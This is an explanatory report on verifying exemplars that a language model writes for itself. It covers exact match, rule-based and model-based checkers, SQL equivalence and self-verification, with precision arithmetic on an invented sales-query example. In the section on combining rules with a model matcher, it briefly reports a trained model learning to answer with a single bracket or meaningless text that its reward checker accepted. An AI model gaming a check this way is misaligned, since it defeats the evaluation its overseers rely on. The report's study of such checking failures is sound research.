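# Checking a Language Model's Self-Generated Exemplars Without Ground Truth

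## What self-generated exemplars are and what there is to check

A language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it is given, called the prompt. A user can describe a task in the prompt and can also include examples of it. For instance, the prompt might contain three film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review for the model to label. Each of the first three is an exemplar, a worked example that consists of an input, an answer and sometimes the reasoning that connects them. In-context learning is the model's use of such exemplars to do the task. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the effect lasts only as long as the exemplars remain in the prompt.

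A self-generated exemplar is one whose answer, and sometimes whose input, comes from the model that will use it. Public datasets supply exemplars for film reviews and school arithmetic, but few users have a dataset for their own task. According to *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025), researchers began to let models write the answers because good annotation is expensive. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that generated exemplars, unlike those from a labelled dataset, are not guaranteed to be correct, but that a model can write exemplars that fit the problem more closely than any in the dataset.

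### How a model writes its own exemplars

The first method of this kind was SG-ICL, which Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested in *Self-Generated In-Context Learning* on four text classification tasks with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Their prompt showed the model a real review and asked for a new one with a particular label, such as "negative". Because the model wrote each input to match a given label, the user needed a complete list of possible labels beforehand. On the two sentiment tasks, eight generated exemplars did better than up to five real ones. Kim and colleagues estimated that a generated exemplar was as useful as about 0.6 of a real one.

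*SELF-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), introduced a year later, does not need the list. The user supplies a task description and one real input. In the first step, the model reads both and generates several new inputs of the same kind (three in the main experiments). The instruction includes the words "new", "diverse" and "creative" to keep the model from copying the real input. In the second step, the same model answers each new input separately, given only the task description and no exemplars. A variant ends the prompt with "Let's think step by step" and keeps the reasoning along with the answer. In the third step, the three pairs of inputs and answers are placed before the real input without anyone checking them, and the model answers the real input.

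Chen and colleagues tested this on 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for language models of the time. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9% without reasoning and from 53.2% to 55.5% with reasoning. The 55.5% equals the accuracy with three real exemplars. Results varied considerably by task, and on one about ordering events in time, accuracy without reasoning fell from 57.6% to 35.6%.

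In the second step, the model answers the invented inputs with no help. If those inputs were about as hard as the real ones, roughly half of the answers used as exemplars in those prompts were wrong. The method still improved accuracy. Even exemplars with random answers did better than no exemplars, though worse than exemplars with the model's own answers.

Analogical prompting, which Yasunaga and colleagues first released in October 2023, combines the steps in a single prompt that tells the model to recall a few relevant and distinct problems, solve them, and then solve the problem it was set. Yasunaga and colleagues also checked the exemplars by hand for 100 mathematics problems, 50 that the model had solved and 50 that it had not. The exemplars were irrelevant in 16 cases, relevant but incorrectly solved in 21, and relevant and correct in 63. These are not overall error rates, because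 half of the sample was chosen from the model's failures. The exemplars were relevant and correct for 35 of the solved problems and 28 of the unsolved ones, a difference too small to infer from the exemplars whether the model solved the problem, or the reverse.

How much exemplars still help depends on the task. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that in mathematics, exemplars only helped strong open models of that time, such as Qwen2.5-72B, to format their answers, while older and weaker models gained more. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, also saw little benefit when they moved self-generated exemplars into a fresh prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 49.9% to 50.5%, compared with 54.6% when it wrote the exemplar and solved the problem in one go. These scores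 are oddly low, since Yasunaga and colleagues had measured 75% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo on the same problems without exemplars. The prompts in the later experiment may have left little room for written reasoning, so some of the gain from writing an exemplar first may come from writing anything at all before answering.

Outside mathematics, the results are different, but mixed. For agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that choosing a suitable exemplar for each task, instead of always using the same one, improved reliability across repeated runs by 20.8 points. Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, found that a few exemplars were enough for simple changes to programs in RAPID, a proprietary robot language that models handle poorly. But *EsoLang-Bench*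 (2026) tested five frontier models on programming problems in five esoteric languages, for which training data are scarce, and found that exemplars added only 0.8 points on average. A few exemplars can evidently teach a model a local convention but not a whole language. Exemplars are therefore most useful for tasks whose conventions are new to the model, and it is usually hard to check whether an exemplar for such a task is correct.

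### Tasks with a validator and tasks without

A validator is a procedure that correctly decides whether an answer is right. Competitive programming comes close to having one, since each problem comes with test cases and a program counts as correct if it passes them all, but the tests are a validator only if they are complete. The rules of a game also serve as a validator. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) let an agent attempt household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated environment that the agent controls through text commands. After each attempt, the environment reports success or failure, which settles whether the agent reached its goal. They stored only the successful attempts and had the agent use them as exemplars for new chores, and its success rate rose from 73% to 89%.

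Clinical coding has no comparable validator. Coders translate a doctor's notes into billing codes, choosing from about 72,000 codes for diagnoses alone. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 doctor-patient encounters. Of all the codes that either team chose, 73% were chosen by both. After clinical auditors removed every code they could not defend, this overlap rose only to 77%. For one note, the teams chose four codes between them, with none in common, and the auditor accepted all four. A user could still pick one team's codes as the reference, meaning the answer that is treated as correct and compared with others, but choosing a reference does not make it a validator.

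In law, a court's decision can serve as the reference for a predicted outcome, but trained readers have to judge whether the argument for that outcome is good. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, used three senior law students for this, all trained in that court's case law and supervised by an expert. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) treats expert evaluation as the gold standard but notes that it takes too much time and money to scale.

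A company's own query or workflow language is an intermediate case, and it misleads because a compiler can check only part of what matters. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns plain requests into automated workflows. The compiler rejects any workflow it cannot parse, about 2% of those from the version of the system that ran on GPT-4, but it does not test whether the others do what the user wanted. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for a daily email with the weather forecast. The workflow sets the location to Seattle and the time zone to Eastern, though the request mentions neither, and a compiler cannot check whether those settings are right for the user.

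### Three questions about one exemplar

Checking whether an exemplar is good involves three separate questions. The first is whether the input is a fair instance of the task, meaning something a real user might ask and that has a definite answer. *When2Call* (2025), which presents a dataset about when a model should use an external tool, reports a manual check of a sample of its synthetic data that found 94% of the answers acceptable but only 82% of the questions. Sometimes only the input is in doubt, as when Nair and colleagues took about 46,000 real workflows from their production system and had GPT-4 write a request that each might have answered.

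The next thing to check is whether the answer is correct, and most checks address this. A correct answer does not establish that the reasoning is sound. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, point out that a model can reach an answer by a shortcut and then write a plausible derivation of it. A filter that looks only at the final answer keeps this exemplar along with one whose reasoning does lead to the answer. Even a validator can't establish that the reasoning is sound. Sarukkai and colleagues found stored attempts that had succeeded despite bad decisions and that led to failures when the agent used them as exemplars. In the human rights cases, answering "violation" every time agrees with the court 77% of the time. The three set-ups of the model did no better than this or beat it by a single case, but the quality of their reasoning differed markedly.

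### Acceptance rates and precision

A check is any procedure, reliable or not, that accepts or rejects exemplars. An exemplar counts as correct if its answer is correct. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct exemplars that the check accepts, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. The user cares about precision, the share of accepted exemplars that are correct.

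Precision follows from the two rates and from the make-up of the pool, the set of candidates from which the user keeps some. Let the pool have N exemplars, a share p of them correct. The check accepts pN × t correct exemplars and (1 − p)N × f incorrect ones. Divide the first by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

*VisionFoundry* (2026), a project that generates images with questions to train vision models, includes an audit that gives real values for p, t and f. People labelled a sample of the generated items by hand and compared their labels with the results of an automatic filter. Of the sampled items, 70.7% were correct and passed, 7.1% were correct and failed, 0.7% were wrong and passed, and 21.4% were wrong and failed. So p was about 78%, t about 91%, f about 3%, and precision 99%. If only one item in five were correct, the same t and f would give a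 precision of about 88%. Precision depends on the pool as well as the check, so a figure measured on one pool does not carry over to another.

This report uses one invented example to illustrate the arithmetic and every check. A company keeps its sales records in a database with its own query language. A user has a model write 1,000 exemplars, each pairing a plain question ("Which customers in Leeds have ordered nothing since March?") with a query meant to answer it. Of these, 600 are correct, but the user doesn't know how many are correct or which ones. A typical wrong query runs without an error and returns a believable list of customers that includes closed accounts, because the company keeps those accounts in the customer table and marks them with a flag that the query ignores. Someone in the sales office would notice the mistake, but the user would not.

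| t | f | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 300 | 320 | 48% |

When t equals f, the formula reduces to p. Whether such a check rejects half of the pool or nine tenths of it, 60% of what remains is correct, as before. The user is left with a smaller pool and, probably, more confidence in it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines the gain from a check as its precision minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers, which is zero here. A strict check doesn't improve the pool just by being strict. The ratio of t to f is what matters, and when f is larger than t, the check makes the pool worse.

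The user sees only how many exemplars the check accepted, not these quantities. If it accepted 660, it could be the check in the fourth row of the table, which has a precision of 82%, or a check that accepts 66% of exemplars regardless of correctness, which has a precision of 60%.

Running the same check again doesn't always help either. If the check in the fourth row errs independently on each run, keeping only the exemplars that pass twice leaves 486 correct and 36 incorrect, a precision of 93%. But *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that this improvement can fail when some wrong answers are easier to accept than others. In the extreme case, the same 120 wrong queries pass every time, perhaps because the check doesn't consider closed accounts, while correct queries still drop out by chance. Two runs then leave 486 correct and 120 incorrect queries, and precision falls to 80%.

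Without a validator, the user of the query language can check a query in several ways. Exact match accepts a query only if it equals the reference, usually after simple normalisation such as removing extra spaces. In self-verification, the model that wrote the query also decides whether it is correct. A judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is correct, with or without a reference, and it can be a different model from the one that wrote the query. Agreement means sampling several queries for the same question, or using several judges, and keeping the answers on which they agree or in which the model is most confident. The user can also run the query on the database, or put the exemplar in a prompt and measure whether the model does better on other questions. An expert from the sales office can check 50 of the 1,000 by hand, which gives an estimate of p but does not show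 whether any particular one of the other 950 is correct.

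## Exact match against one reference answer

To check an exemplar by exact match, a script extracts the answer from the model's response, for example the text after the word "Answer". It normalises this answer and the reference in the same way, usually by lowercasing both and removing punctuation and extra spaces. It then accepts the exemplar if the two strings are identical. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

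In mathematics, people often use a rule-based checker, a program that compares an answer with the reference but also recognises equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Most measurements of such checkers come from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards the model for each answer the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the errors involved. They report that the way a script extracts the answer, which is the first step, can shift a model's score on the MATH set of competition problems by up to 10 points.

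### Where the reference comes from

A user who has a trustworthy reference for an input already has an exemplar for it, because the reference can go into the prompt. Comparing the model's answer with the reference is mainly useful in two situations. If the reference contains only an answer and the user wants exemplars with reasoning, a match identifies reasoning that at least reaches the correct answer. If the user has references for only some inputs, comparing answers on those inputs can help estimate how often the model is right on the others.

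Without a validator, every source of references has a weakness. An old dataset may be out of date. If the company's analysts wrote their queries before anyone flagged closed accounts, those queries are no longer right. A user can also write a seed example (a question and its query) by hand, have the model reword the question ten times, and use the original query as the reference for all ten. That works only if the rewording preserves the meaning, and "Which customers in Leeds have gone quiet?" omits the start date. Finally, the user can use a second generated answer as the reference. If the same model writes both answers, a match shows that the model repeats itself. A model with no information about closed accounts will probably ignore the flag both times.

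References written by people can also be partial copies of what they are meant to check. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked personal information in the texts. When they disagreed and nobody resolved the disagreement, the official reference kept the first annotator's version in 98.7% of cases. The first annotator's labels scored 91.6 out of 100 against that reference, but 86.7 against an expert's fresh annotation of the same texts.

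### Different wording and different valid answers

Exact match rejects some correct answers because they are written differently from the reference. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that identifies the airline in a photograph of a jet as "Air France". The benchmark marks this wrong because its reference is "Airfrance".

Other correct answers differ from the reference in meaning. For the question about customers in Leeds who have ordered nothing since March, the sales office might accept three queries. One counts from 1 March, one from 1 April, and one from 1 March but leaves out customers who have never ordered. These queries return different lists, so reformatting can't turn one into another.

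Neither problem is new. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest in which systems answered real Google searches, with references from five annotators per question. When human raters rechecked the answers, almost every system's accuracy rose by 20% to 25% under the strictest definition of correctness, and by twice as much when the raters accepted any valid reading of the question. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) found that raters considered 55% of non-matching pairs equivalent. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) also traced more than half of the failures of string matching to equivalent answers.

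### The expected score when several answers are valid

Suppose a question has k valid answers. The model gives valid answer i with probability g_i, and the reference is valid answer i with probability r_i. If the two are independent, they coincide on answer i with probability g_i r_i, and the expected score is the sum over all valid answers:

score = g_1 r_1 + g_2 r_2 + … + g_k r_k

The model's true accuracy, a, is g_1 + g_2 + … + g_k. If the model is equally likely to give each valid answer, every g_i equals a/k and comes out of the sum. What remains is r_1 + … + r_k, which is 1 as long as the reference is valid. So:

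score = a/k

The result is the same if the reference is equally likely to be any of the k answers, no matter which of them the model tends to give. The score is higher than a/k, and can reach a, when the model and the writer of the reference tend to give the same answer, but it can fall to zero when they tend to give different ones.

In the running example, a is 0.6. With k = 3 for every question, exact match accepts 200 of the 600 correct queries. If every reference is valid and the script compares strings strictly, it accepts none of the 400 incorrect ones. The true acceptance rate t is then one third, the false acceptance rate f is zero, and precision is 100%. But exact match also discards 800 queries, half of which are correct, and its score of 20% understates the model's accuracy by a factor of three.

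The 200 that remain are also a biased selection. If the reference always counts from 1 March, so does every exemplar that the check accepts, and a model that learns from them will do the same. That helps if the office has such a convention, but otherwise the model learns a rule that nobody chose. The selection also favours questions with only one valid answer. Suppose 300 of the correct queries belong to questions with one valid answer and 300 to questions with five. If exact match keeps all 300 of the first group and 60 of the second, the second group falls from half of the correct queries to a sixth of those kept.

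If the reference is a second answer from the same model, r_i equals g_i, and wrong answers can match too. In the example, each of the three valid queries has a probability of 0.2, so both attempts produce the same valid query with a probability of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12. If all the errors are the same query, the one that ignores closed accounts, it has a probability of 0.4 and appears twice with a probability of 0.16. Of 1,000 exemplars, the check then accepts 120 correct ones and 160 incorrect ones. Its precision is 43%, which is worse than the 60% of the unfiltered pool. If the errors were all different, almost none would appear twice and precision would be close to 100%, but the user usually doesn't know which case applies.

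### How many correct answers rule-based checkers reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer agreed with the reference. Two people also labelled 1,000 of the items and agreed with GPT-4o almost completely. On one strong model's answers, the checkers accepted an average of 86%, 92% and 93% of the correct answers, and about 99% or more of what they accepted was correct. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. On a dataset of general science questions, the checkers accepted only 35%, 58% and 47% of the correct answers. These rates also fell as the models got stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to compare.

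In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at the rejected answers instead. They had a model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and a rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two other models re-examined the rejected answers, and both judged the same 38.5% correct. The researchers read 200 of those and found that the models had misjudged one. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

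The 38.5% figure is the share of rejected answers that are correct, not the share of correct answers that are rejected, and like precision it depends on the pool of answers. Of roughly a million answers, at most about 774,000 passed, so the 87,000 wrongly rejected ones were at least about a tenth of all the correct answers. The true acceptance rate was therefore 0.90 or below, close to what Huang and colleagues measured.

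On a physics benchmark, rule-based checking accepted a much lower share of correct answers, an estimated 29.65%. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 280 olympiad sub-problems 24 times each. A rule-based checker accepted 739 of the 6,720 answers, and a judge model then accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 that the checker had rejected. The estimate is 739 divided by the 2,492 answers accepted in total. It assumes that every accepted answer was correct, which nobody verified for the individual answers. If half of the judge's acceptances were mistakes, the share would be 46%. Nearly all of the disagreement concerned equations, intervals, numbers, lists and short phrases. The checker and the judge almost always agreed on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

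The type of answer matters in other fields too. Ye, Niu and colleagues had a judge model review about 37,000 answers marked wrong on six benchmarks of questions about images. When people reviewed 570 of these, 97.6% of the judge's acceptances were right. The judge accepted 39.2% of the supposed errors when the answer was a list or had several parts, and 36.4% when the model had to read text in the image. The acceptance rate was lowest for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. On a chart benchmark where most answers are numbers, it was between 0% and 4% for each model. A user can therefore reduce false rejections by asking for answers that are easy to compare, though a user who needs code in a query language can't ask for a number instead.

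All these studies count an answer as correct only if it means the same as a reference. They therefore measure only how many correct answers exact match rejects because they are written differently. Any valid answers it rejects because they differ in meaning from the reference would add to that number.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured that further loss in *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations*. A phrase break is a place where a speaker can pause, and most sentences allow several good arrangements of pauses. The researchers collected 1,356 arrangements for 300 Korean sentences. Two people rated each arrangement from 1 to 5, and two others accepted or rejected it. Exact match against one expert's version accepted far fewer good arrangements than people did. The gap was 26.6 percentage points for arrangements with an average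 rating from 4 to just below 5, and 13.4 points for those rated 5. For poor arrangements the gap was under 3 points, so exact match rejected them about as often as people did.

### Normalisation and equivalence rules

Better normalisation is the easiest fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten references, all mathematically identical to the originals. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers in formats it was supposed to handle. Before filtering, a user can run a similar test by rewriting some references in harmless ways and counting how many the check rejects. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) recommends including such rewrites in any audit of a scoring method and documenting which conventions for spelling, dates, times and units the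 method accepts.

Normalisation can also cause a wrong answer to be accepted. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge in many cultures, reduces words to their stems in languages such as Arabic and removes accents in Spanish, French and Greek, but its organisers chose not to accept answers that are only similar in meaning. If people somewhere have a croissant for breakfast, for example, "cake" is similar but wrong. In SQL, the standard database query language, single quotes mark text while double quotes can mark a column name, so a script that treats all quotes alike may accept a query that does something else.

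For SQL queries, equivalence rules go further than normalisation. The two usual checks for generated SQL are exact set matching, which compares the query's parts with the reference's in any order, and execution, which runs both queries and compares the results. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, showed that both make many errors. If the reference finds the heaviest dog using the maximum weight, exact set matching rejects a query that sorts the dogs by weight and takes the first. It also accepts some wrong queries, because it ignores the conditions that link two tables and the number of rows requested. Execution accepts a wrong query whenever that query and the reference happen to return the same result on the test data.

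Their alternative, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), parses each query into a tree that represents its structure, rewrites the tree by fixed rules and compares the results. Some rules always hold, while others depend on the database. For example, counting all rows and counting the entries in one column give the same number only if that column has no empty entries. ETM applies such a rule only when the schema, the formal description of the database, guarantees the condition.

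The published error rates are shares of all queries, but combining them with the scores gives t and f. The table does this for DAIL-SQL, a system that uses GPT-4, on the difficult BIRD benchmark. Ascoli and colleagues' error analysis suggests that about 33% of its queries were correct.

| Check | t | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set matching | 0.20 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Execution | 1.00 | 0.26 | 65% |
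| ETM | 0.97 | under 0.01 | 99% |

Exact set matching does especially badly here because its parser fails on many of BIRD's longer queries. But it also penalised models for their style on Spider, an easier benchmark. CodeS, which was fine-tuned on Spider's own queries, scored 83.0% by execution, and C3, which prompts ChatGPT without examples, scored 79.5%. Their scores were 73.7% and 43.9% with exact set matching, and 73.2% and 58.5% with ETM. Much of the gap under exact set matching came from C3's unfamiliar way of writing queries. Filtering exemplars by exact set matching would likewise keep those that resemble the reference in style.

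No program can decide in every case whether two SQL queries are equivalent, so any set of rules will miss some equivalent pairs. A company with its own query language would also have to write the parser and the rules itself. Even perfect rules would reject two of the three valid queries about Leeds, because those queries return different lists.

### Several references

If valid answers differ in meaning, the user can list several and accept an exemplar that matches any one. If the list contains m of the k equally likely valid answers, the expected score rises from a/k to am/k. Two references per question would recover 400 of the 600 correct queries in the example, and three would recover them all. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that the check's accuracy depends on how complete the list is. Completing the list takes a lot of work because someone has to think of valid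 answers that nobody has given yet.

Park and colleagues used models to generate the additional references. In each of 20 rounds per sentence, GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 was given a different selection from 128 expert examples and generated an arrangement of pauses. The researchers kept every arrangement that came up more than twice. This reduced the gap between exact match and human acceptance from 26.6 points to about 7, and from 13.4 to under 2 for the phrasings with the highest rating.

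The method still needed experts to write the 128 examples, and it may not transfer to tasks that the model does badly. Each wrong reference admits every exemplar that repeats its mistake. Keeping only the proposals that recur removes occasional slips, but a model that regularly overlooks closed accounts will keep producing the same faulty query, and adding that query to the references could admit all 400 incorrect exemplars. This repair needs expert review more than any of the others, though reading a few candidate references per question is less work than writing them.

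### A model that compares answers with the reference

A user can give a language model the question, the reference and the new answer, and ask whether the two answers are equivalent, instead of writing rules to compare them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this answer matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The model only has to compare two answers, not solve the problem, and even a small model can do that well. On MATH, they treated a rule-based checker's verdicts as the truth and measured each model's agreement with them, corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it.

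Chandak and colleagues graded 800 responses by hand for questions with answers in ordinary language, and found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But they first removed every question that seemed to have more than one correct answer or was too vague without its multiple-choice options. This cut the datasets by more than half and shifted the remainder towards science and engineering. They say that their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers, and that matching is unsuitable for code, translations, summaries and proofs. The query exemplars are code and have several correct answers, so they fall outside the tested range. A matcher could recognise that two differently written queries both count from 1 March, but if it follows its instructions, it will still reject the one that counts from 1 April.

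For some tasks, comparing an answer with a reference is harder than checking the answer directly. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop, but deciding whether two networks have the same structure can take far more computation. A model used for matching may also ignore the reference and rely on its own answer instead.

Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by running the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a model. The true acceptance rate rose by about 3 points, and precision stayed at about 98%. The combination's weakness appeared only in training. When they used one fine-tuned matcher to reward another model, that model learned to answer with a single bracket or meaningless text, which the matcher accepted. A fixed pool of exemplars doesn't adapt to the check in this way, but a few of its answers may be empty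 or garbled, and it is sensible to remove these by rule before running a matcher.

### False acceptances and wrong references

False acceptances are rare when the reference is right and the comparison is strict, but a bug in the checker can cause them. Gupta and Joshi report that one mathematics checker accepts whole numbers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows a small relative error, which is reasonable for measurements but not for counts. Unsound reasoning also passes more often when answers are short, since a model that guesses on a true-or-false question will match the reference half the time.

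Wrong references are a larger problem, and none of the repairs so far deals with them. Studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of text-to-SQL items and in 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a toolkit that helps SQL experts find and correct such errors in BIRD and one other benchmark. ETM's 99% precision on BIRD therefore measures agreement with references that are not all correct.

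When the reference is wrong, the check rejects every correct answer and accepts any answer that makes the same mistake. Suppose that one question in five, like the one about Leeds, has a reference that dates from before the closed-account flag, and that half of the model's wrong queries on those questions are identical to the outdated reference. Correct queries can match only on the other four fifths of the questions, so with k = 3, 160 correct queries match. Of the 400 incorrect queries, 80 belong to questions with an outdated reference, and 40 of these match it. The check therefore accepts 200 exemplars with a precision of 80%. With valid references throughout, it also accepted 200, but its precision was 100%.

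Reading some of the rejected exemplars can reveal the problem. When Xu and colleagues used two models to look for wrongly rejected answers, they also found three questions with wrong references. In the company's case, a current query that excludes closed accounts would appear among the rejects next to an old reference that includes them, and someone in the sales office could see at once which to keep.

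## The model checks its own exemplars

A user who has no reference answer for a question can ask the model that wrote the answer whether it is correct. This self-verification requires at least one more model call per exemplar, but no expert or second model.

### Forms of self-verification

The simplest check is to ask the model for a direct verdict. The user gives it only the question and the answer in a fresh context, meaning a new prompt without the text in which the model produced the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* prompts the model to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer. The model must consider whether the answer is accurate, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the answer addresses the whole question, and explain its analysis before writing "correct" or "incorrect".

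A user can also get a probability that an exemplar is correct. The model may state one after its verdict, such as "0.8", or a program may read the probability that the model assigns to "correct" as its next word. The user then sets a threshold and keeps the exemplars above it. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, had a model score several of its own answers to a question from 0 to 1. A script dropped the answers below a threshold and, from the rest, kept the one whose text had the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length. A model can assign a high probability to a mistake that it makes every time, so a high probability does not prove that an exemplar is correct.

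In the third form, the model solves the problem again in a fresh context, without seeing its first answer, and the exemplar passes if the two answers agree. The second answer serves as the reference, so errors that the model repeats will pass. With more than two attempts, the check becomes a majority vote.

### When checking is easier than solving

The argument for self-verification is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Finding a root of x³ − 4x² − 7x + 10 = 0 takes some work, but checking the root 5 takes one line: 125 − 100 − 35 + 10 = 0. The substitution also doesn't repeat any step of the method that produced the root, so a slip in that method can't carry over into the check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is similar, since it only requires looking for repeated numbers in rows, columns and boxes.

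Other tasks have no such shortcut. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably give that answer and then confirm it, because both steps rely on the same error. To check which lung a shadow is in, a model has to read the scan again, this time with a plausible answer already in its input. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that self-verification can then amount to judging almost the same problem a second time.

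A model can check facts somewhat better than the Sydney example suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models from four families on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an invented disease. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could produce the answer and whether it could tell the right answer from a wrong one. In every family, the models learned to recognise the answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

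GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real data from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the right value for events with little written about them. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could also recall it. They reached this last stage earliest for stock index prices and never reached it for lottery numbers.

These results have two limits for a user with a pool of exemplars. First, the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests, whereas a model checking its own exemplars has to judge the wrong answers it found most plausible. Second, when Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models switched to producing the new answer but went on accepting both. Exemplars with outdated answers could therefore pass the check even if the model no longer writes such answers. The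 check is even less useful for the company's flag for closed accounts, because a model that has read nothing about the flag is still at the lottery-number stage.

Chandak and colleagues point out that a task becomes easier to solve as more answers count as correct, since the model only has to find one of them. A checker must judge any answer it is given, including ones that are barely valid or barely invalid. For the question about Leeds, a model needs only one of three valid queries, but to check any query it must know that counting from 1 April is acceptable and that including closed accounts is not. Checking can still be easy when many answers are valid, if the rule for validity is simple. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but checking whether a number is odd is trivial.

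### Verifier gain

Verifier gain, the precision of a check minus the accuracy of the solver (the model that wrote the answers), depends on p as well as on t and f. The solver's accuracy in a pool of exemplars is p, so:

gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The gain shrinks as p approaches 1, because a nearly perfect pool has little left to improve.

Suppose the model that wrote the 1,000 queries checks them with t = 0.9 and f = 0.7. It accepts 540 of the 600 correct queries and 280 of the 400 incorrect ones. The user keeps these 820, and precision rises from 60% to only 65.9%. The check looks better judged by the 180 queries it rejects, two thirds of which are wrong. But the user puts the accepted queries in the prompt, and about a third of those are still wrong.

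*When Does Verification Pay Off?* measured this gain for 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its nine benchmarks were three synthetic tasks (Sudoku, small logic puzzles and multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices), two sets of mathematics problems and four tests of knowledge or common sense. The main comparison used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, all trained further after pretraining. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families, and the researchers averaged the results for each of these three groups separately.

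They also tested whether the calculated gain predicts the actual improvement in accuracy. In each of 144 solver-verifier pairs, the solver kept answering a problem until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. The improvement followed the calculated gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three. One round of verdicts on answers already known to be right or wrong is therefore enough to estimate the benefit.

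Self-verification produced the smallest gains, and verification across families produced the largest. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves. Their verdicts were more accurate overall, but they also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Overall accuracy hides this when most answers are right. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families in the study, the gain from self-verification was close to zero.

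One explanation is that these models had already checked their work. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check is less likely to catch an error that the first one missed. The evidence for this explanation comes from comparing four model families that also differ in many other ways. Still, the strongest current models also reason at length before they answer, and there is no obvious reason why they would avoid the problem.

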